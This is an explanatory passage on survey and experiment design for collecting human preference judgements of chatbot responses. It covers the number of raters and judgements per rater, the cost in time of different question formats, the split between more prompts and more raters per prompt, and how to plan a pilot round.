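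For higher moments the difference is much larger. When each rater makes k comparisons, the number of raters sufficient to estimate the k-th moment with error ε grows in proportion to

k × (2π)^k × d^⌈k/2⌉ / ε²,

apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features. For the fourth moment with ten features, the part before the division by ε² is about 620,000. With only two comparisons per rater, the corresponding figure is about 1.5 quadrillion. Both are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they are better for ranking designs than for planning one. Still, nothing in the theory promises a usable fourth moment from 12,000 judgements.

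### Paying for time instead of judgements

The comparisons so far assume that every judgement costs the same, which makes designs with many raters look better than they are. In a consumer-choice experiment reported in *Supervised Machine Learning for Eliciting Individual Demand* (2019), choosing between two options took about 2 seconds, but reading the instructions took 80 seconds. A participant who answered only one question would have spent 98% of the time on instructions.

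Judging chatbot responses takes longer than that. Suppose a comparison takes 40 seconds and the instructions again take 80. Then 12,000 raters with one judgement each need 400 hours, 6,000 raters with two need 267, and 600 raters with twenty need 147. In 400 hours, the developer could have 9,000 raters with two judgements each or about 1,640 with twenty. The standard error for the share of gentle raters is then 0.6 points with two judgements each and 0.7 with twenty, so the two-judgement design loses nearly all its advantage. On each of the other features, the standard error is 11 points with two judgements each and 4 with twenty.

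For an overall average, survey statisticians have a simple formula for the best number of judgements per rater:

n = √[(start-up time / time per judgement) × (variance within raters / variance between raters)].

In this example both ratios are about 2, so the best n is 2. If recruitment and screening raised the start-up time to 10 minutes, the best n would be between 5 and 6. A developer that wants to find preference types should use a larger n, because the formula doesn't account for the value of linked answers.

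Checking raters' effort also uses more of the budget as the number of raters grows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme that gives raters base pay, plus a bonus if they pass a test on questions with highly certain answers. One such question per rater would increase the number of judgements by 5% in the 600-rater design and double it in the 12,000-rater design.

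### The price of a larger menu

*A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed prices by question format. The study timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, as they ranked New York hotels described by guest rating, price and two travel times. Ranking l hotels took about 5.33 × l seconds, or 11 seconds for a pair, 16 for three and 21 for four. At the average pay of $3.16 an hour, a pair cost just under one cent and a ranking of three cost 1.4 cents.

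Another group of workers saw ten hotels and ranked only their top k, which took about 32.25 + 1.38 × k seconds. Naming a favourite took about 34 seconds and ranking all ten took about 46. Workers spent most of that time reading and forming an opinion, so asking for the whole ranking instead of just the favourite added only about 12 seconds.

By this measure, 12,000 pairs take the same labelling time as 8,000 rankings of three or 6,000 rankings of four. The next table gives the labelling time for the designs that detect a split between weights of +0.5 and −0.5, taken from the section on rankings. Nobody timed the choice of a favourite from three, so the table uses the time for a full ranking as an upper limit.

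| Question | Raters | Answering time | With 80 seconds of instructions per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked pairs | 1,100 | 6.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Favourite of three | 1,300 | up to 5.8 hours | up to 35 hours |
| Full ranking of three | 325 | 1.4 hours | 9 hours |

Ranking all three is the cheapest option by a wide margin, provided that raters take as much care over second place as over first.

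Other timings are less precise but consistent with these. Participants in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute, or 8 to 10 questions that involved ranking or clustering. They found ranking slightly more effort, but it was the format they most often preferred. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) found similar response times for all voting formats except one that combined approving three options with a ranking, which took significantly longer.

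None of these tasks involved long text. Raters can quickly read four numbers for each of two hotels, but a rater comparing four 300-word responses may forget the first before finishing the last, so labelling time could rise faster than the number of responses. A developer can check this cheaply by timing a few dozen raters on each format with its own prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an algorithm that picks each question by how much information it should yield for each cent spent. In simulations with a budget of 90 cents, the algorithm needed 20–24% less money than random questions to reach a given accuracy. One version almost always asked for a full ranking of ten items. But the simulated people followed the Plackett–Luce model at every rank and had no hidden types, which is the most favourable case for long rankings.

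### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

Researchers who study AI model evaluation face a similar choice between more items and more raters per item, and their advice conflicts.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted simulations to seven datasets to measure how reliably a test could distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. For many measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than covering more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this work to five datasets with categorical labels and found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, with more than ten per item.

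These studies treated each item's ratings as if they came from a different set of people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked who gave each rating. In one dataset, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch for toxicity. When the simulation kept those batches intact, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy between two models rose from 500 to 2,500. The worse model had 30% of its responses randomly altered, so smaller differences would need more ratings.

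The best number of raters per item depended on the measure used to compare models. In DICES, the safety dataset in which 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations, Pandita and colleagues needed 1,000 ratings (100 raters on each of ten conversations) to compare models by how well they matched the distribution of answers. They needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, to compare models by the majority answer. In the toxicity data, one rater per comment was best for majority answers.

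Two other studies support labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated evaluations of translation systems and got more stable rankings from one rating on each of n documents than from two ratings on each of n/2. Having one rater judge every system's version of a document also made rankings much more stable, roughly doubling stability for English–German. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used some of a panel's votes to predict how the whole panel would label emotions. At all 15 budget levels, predictions were better when the budget was spread over more items than when it was concentrated on fewer, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. A second extra vote on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

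The best way to divide the budget depends largely on what the developer wants to estimate. For an average over prompts, labelling a new prompt is at least as useful as adding another rater to an old one, unless prompts are expensive to write. To learn how opinion divides on a particular prompt, the developer needs several raters to label it. A dataset meant to reveal preference types needs both new prompts and prompts labelled by several raters, so five shared comparisons and 15 mostly unshared ones is a reasonable split of a rater's 20 judgements.

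A formula from Lee shows how little can be learned about any single prompt. To detect a win rate of 50% plus or minus δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

2.63 / δ²

independent decisive judgements. All 12,000 together could detect a win rate of 51.5%. Divided among 600 prompts, with 20 raters each, they could detect only lopsided preferences of about 86% or more. Pooled over all prompts but collected from 600 raters, they could detect about 54%, because of the resemblance between answers from the same person.

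### A pilot and then a main round

The allocations above assume that the designer already knows which anchors separate the types and which features matter. Designers usually don't know this in advance, but they can spend part of the budget on a pilot to find out.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the margin between two models, then using the formula to check whether the main study is within budget. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, which implies that the main study needs about 731 judgements. That figure is very rough because the pilot's win rate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true margin could easily be twice as large, or zero. A pilot this small can show that a comparison needs few judgements, but it can't reliably estimate how many a close comparison needs.

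He also proves that screening prompts first and then focusing on the most informative kinds helps if the signal is concentrated in a few kinds. If the signal is spread evenly, as it was in most of the chatbot comparisons he examined, no allocation does substantially better than sampling prompts in their natural proportions. With 20 kinds of prompt, his rule implies at least 30 screening judgements for each, or 600 in all, after which the developer keeps the top 10–30%.

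A developer looking for preference types should not select prompts for their one-sided win rates, because that would discard a pair on which two equally common types disagree, where the win rate is near 50%. The pilot should instead look for questions whose answers predict a rater's other answers.

One plan for the 12,000 judgements is a pilot of 150 raters with 20 judgements each, followed by a main round of 3,000 raters with three each. The pilot uses 3,000 judgements and should include about 15 gentle raters. It records rater identifiers, display order, response times and written reasons. In the main round, everyone answers two anchor questions from the pilot and one other question.

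The main round gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the share of gentle raters. The second anchor also lets the analyst estimate the error rate instead of assuming 12%. If the remaining question still covers all 15 features, the two rounds together give a standard error of about 9 points on each feature, no better than 2,000 raters with six judgements each. Using two rounds helps when the pilot narrows the list of features. If the pilot shows that only five features divide the types, the main round alone reduces the standard error on those five to about 8 points. The analyst should report the main round's estimates for these features, since the pilot's will be partly due to chance.

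A designer who already knew the anchors and the five features could reduce the error to 5 points by skipping the pilot and asking 2,000 raters six questions. The pilot is worth running when the designer lacks that knowledge, but with only 15 gentle raters, it will miss features on which the types differ by less than about 25 points.

### When the pilot's raters are unrepresentative

Suppose the developer recruits the pilot's 150 raters from a programming forum where only 1% of people want gentle comments. There is a 22% chance that the pilot contains no gentle raters, and one or two would look like noise. The designer then chooses anchors that separate other groups, such as people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones, and drops bluntness from the list. The main round may be perfectly representative and still fail to identify gentle raters, because it includes no questions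 that test for bluntness. If the pilot contained no gentle raters, collecting more judgements from the same 150 people would not have helped.

Error rates may also differ between the pilot and the main round. If 10% of raters are gentle, and hurried raters in the main round get an anchor wrong 20% of the time while careful pilot raters got it wrong 12% of the time, an analyst who uses the pilot's error rate will estimate that 18% are gentle. A second anchor would reveal the problem, because the two answers would disagree 32% of the time, rather than the 21% expected from the pilot's error rate.

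The developer should therefore recruit the pilot from the same sources as the main round, adding extra raters from groups it suspects are unusual. It should estimate the share of each type from the main round, or from a pilot reweighted to match the population. It is also sensible to hold back some of the budget. Fifty randomly chosen people in the main round could answer the pilot's full set of 20 questions, which would use 1,000 judgements. If 10% of the population is gentle, about five of these people will be gentle. That is too few to measure a new type, but it may be enough to show that the pilot missed one while there is still budget left to change the anchors.
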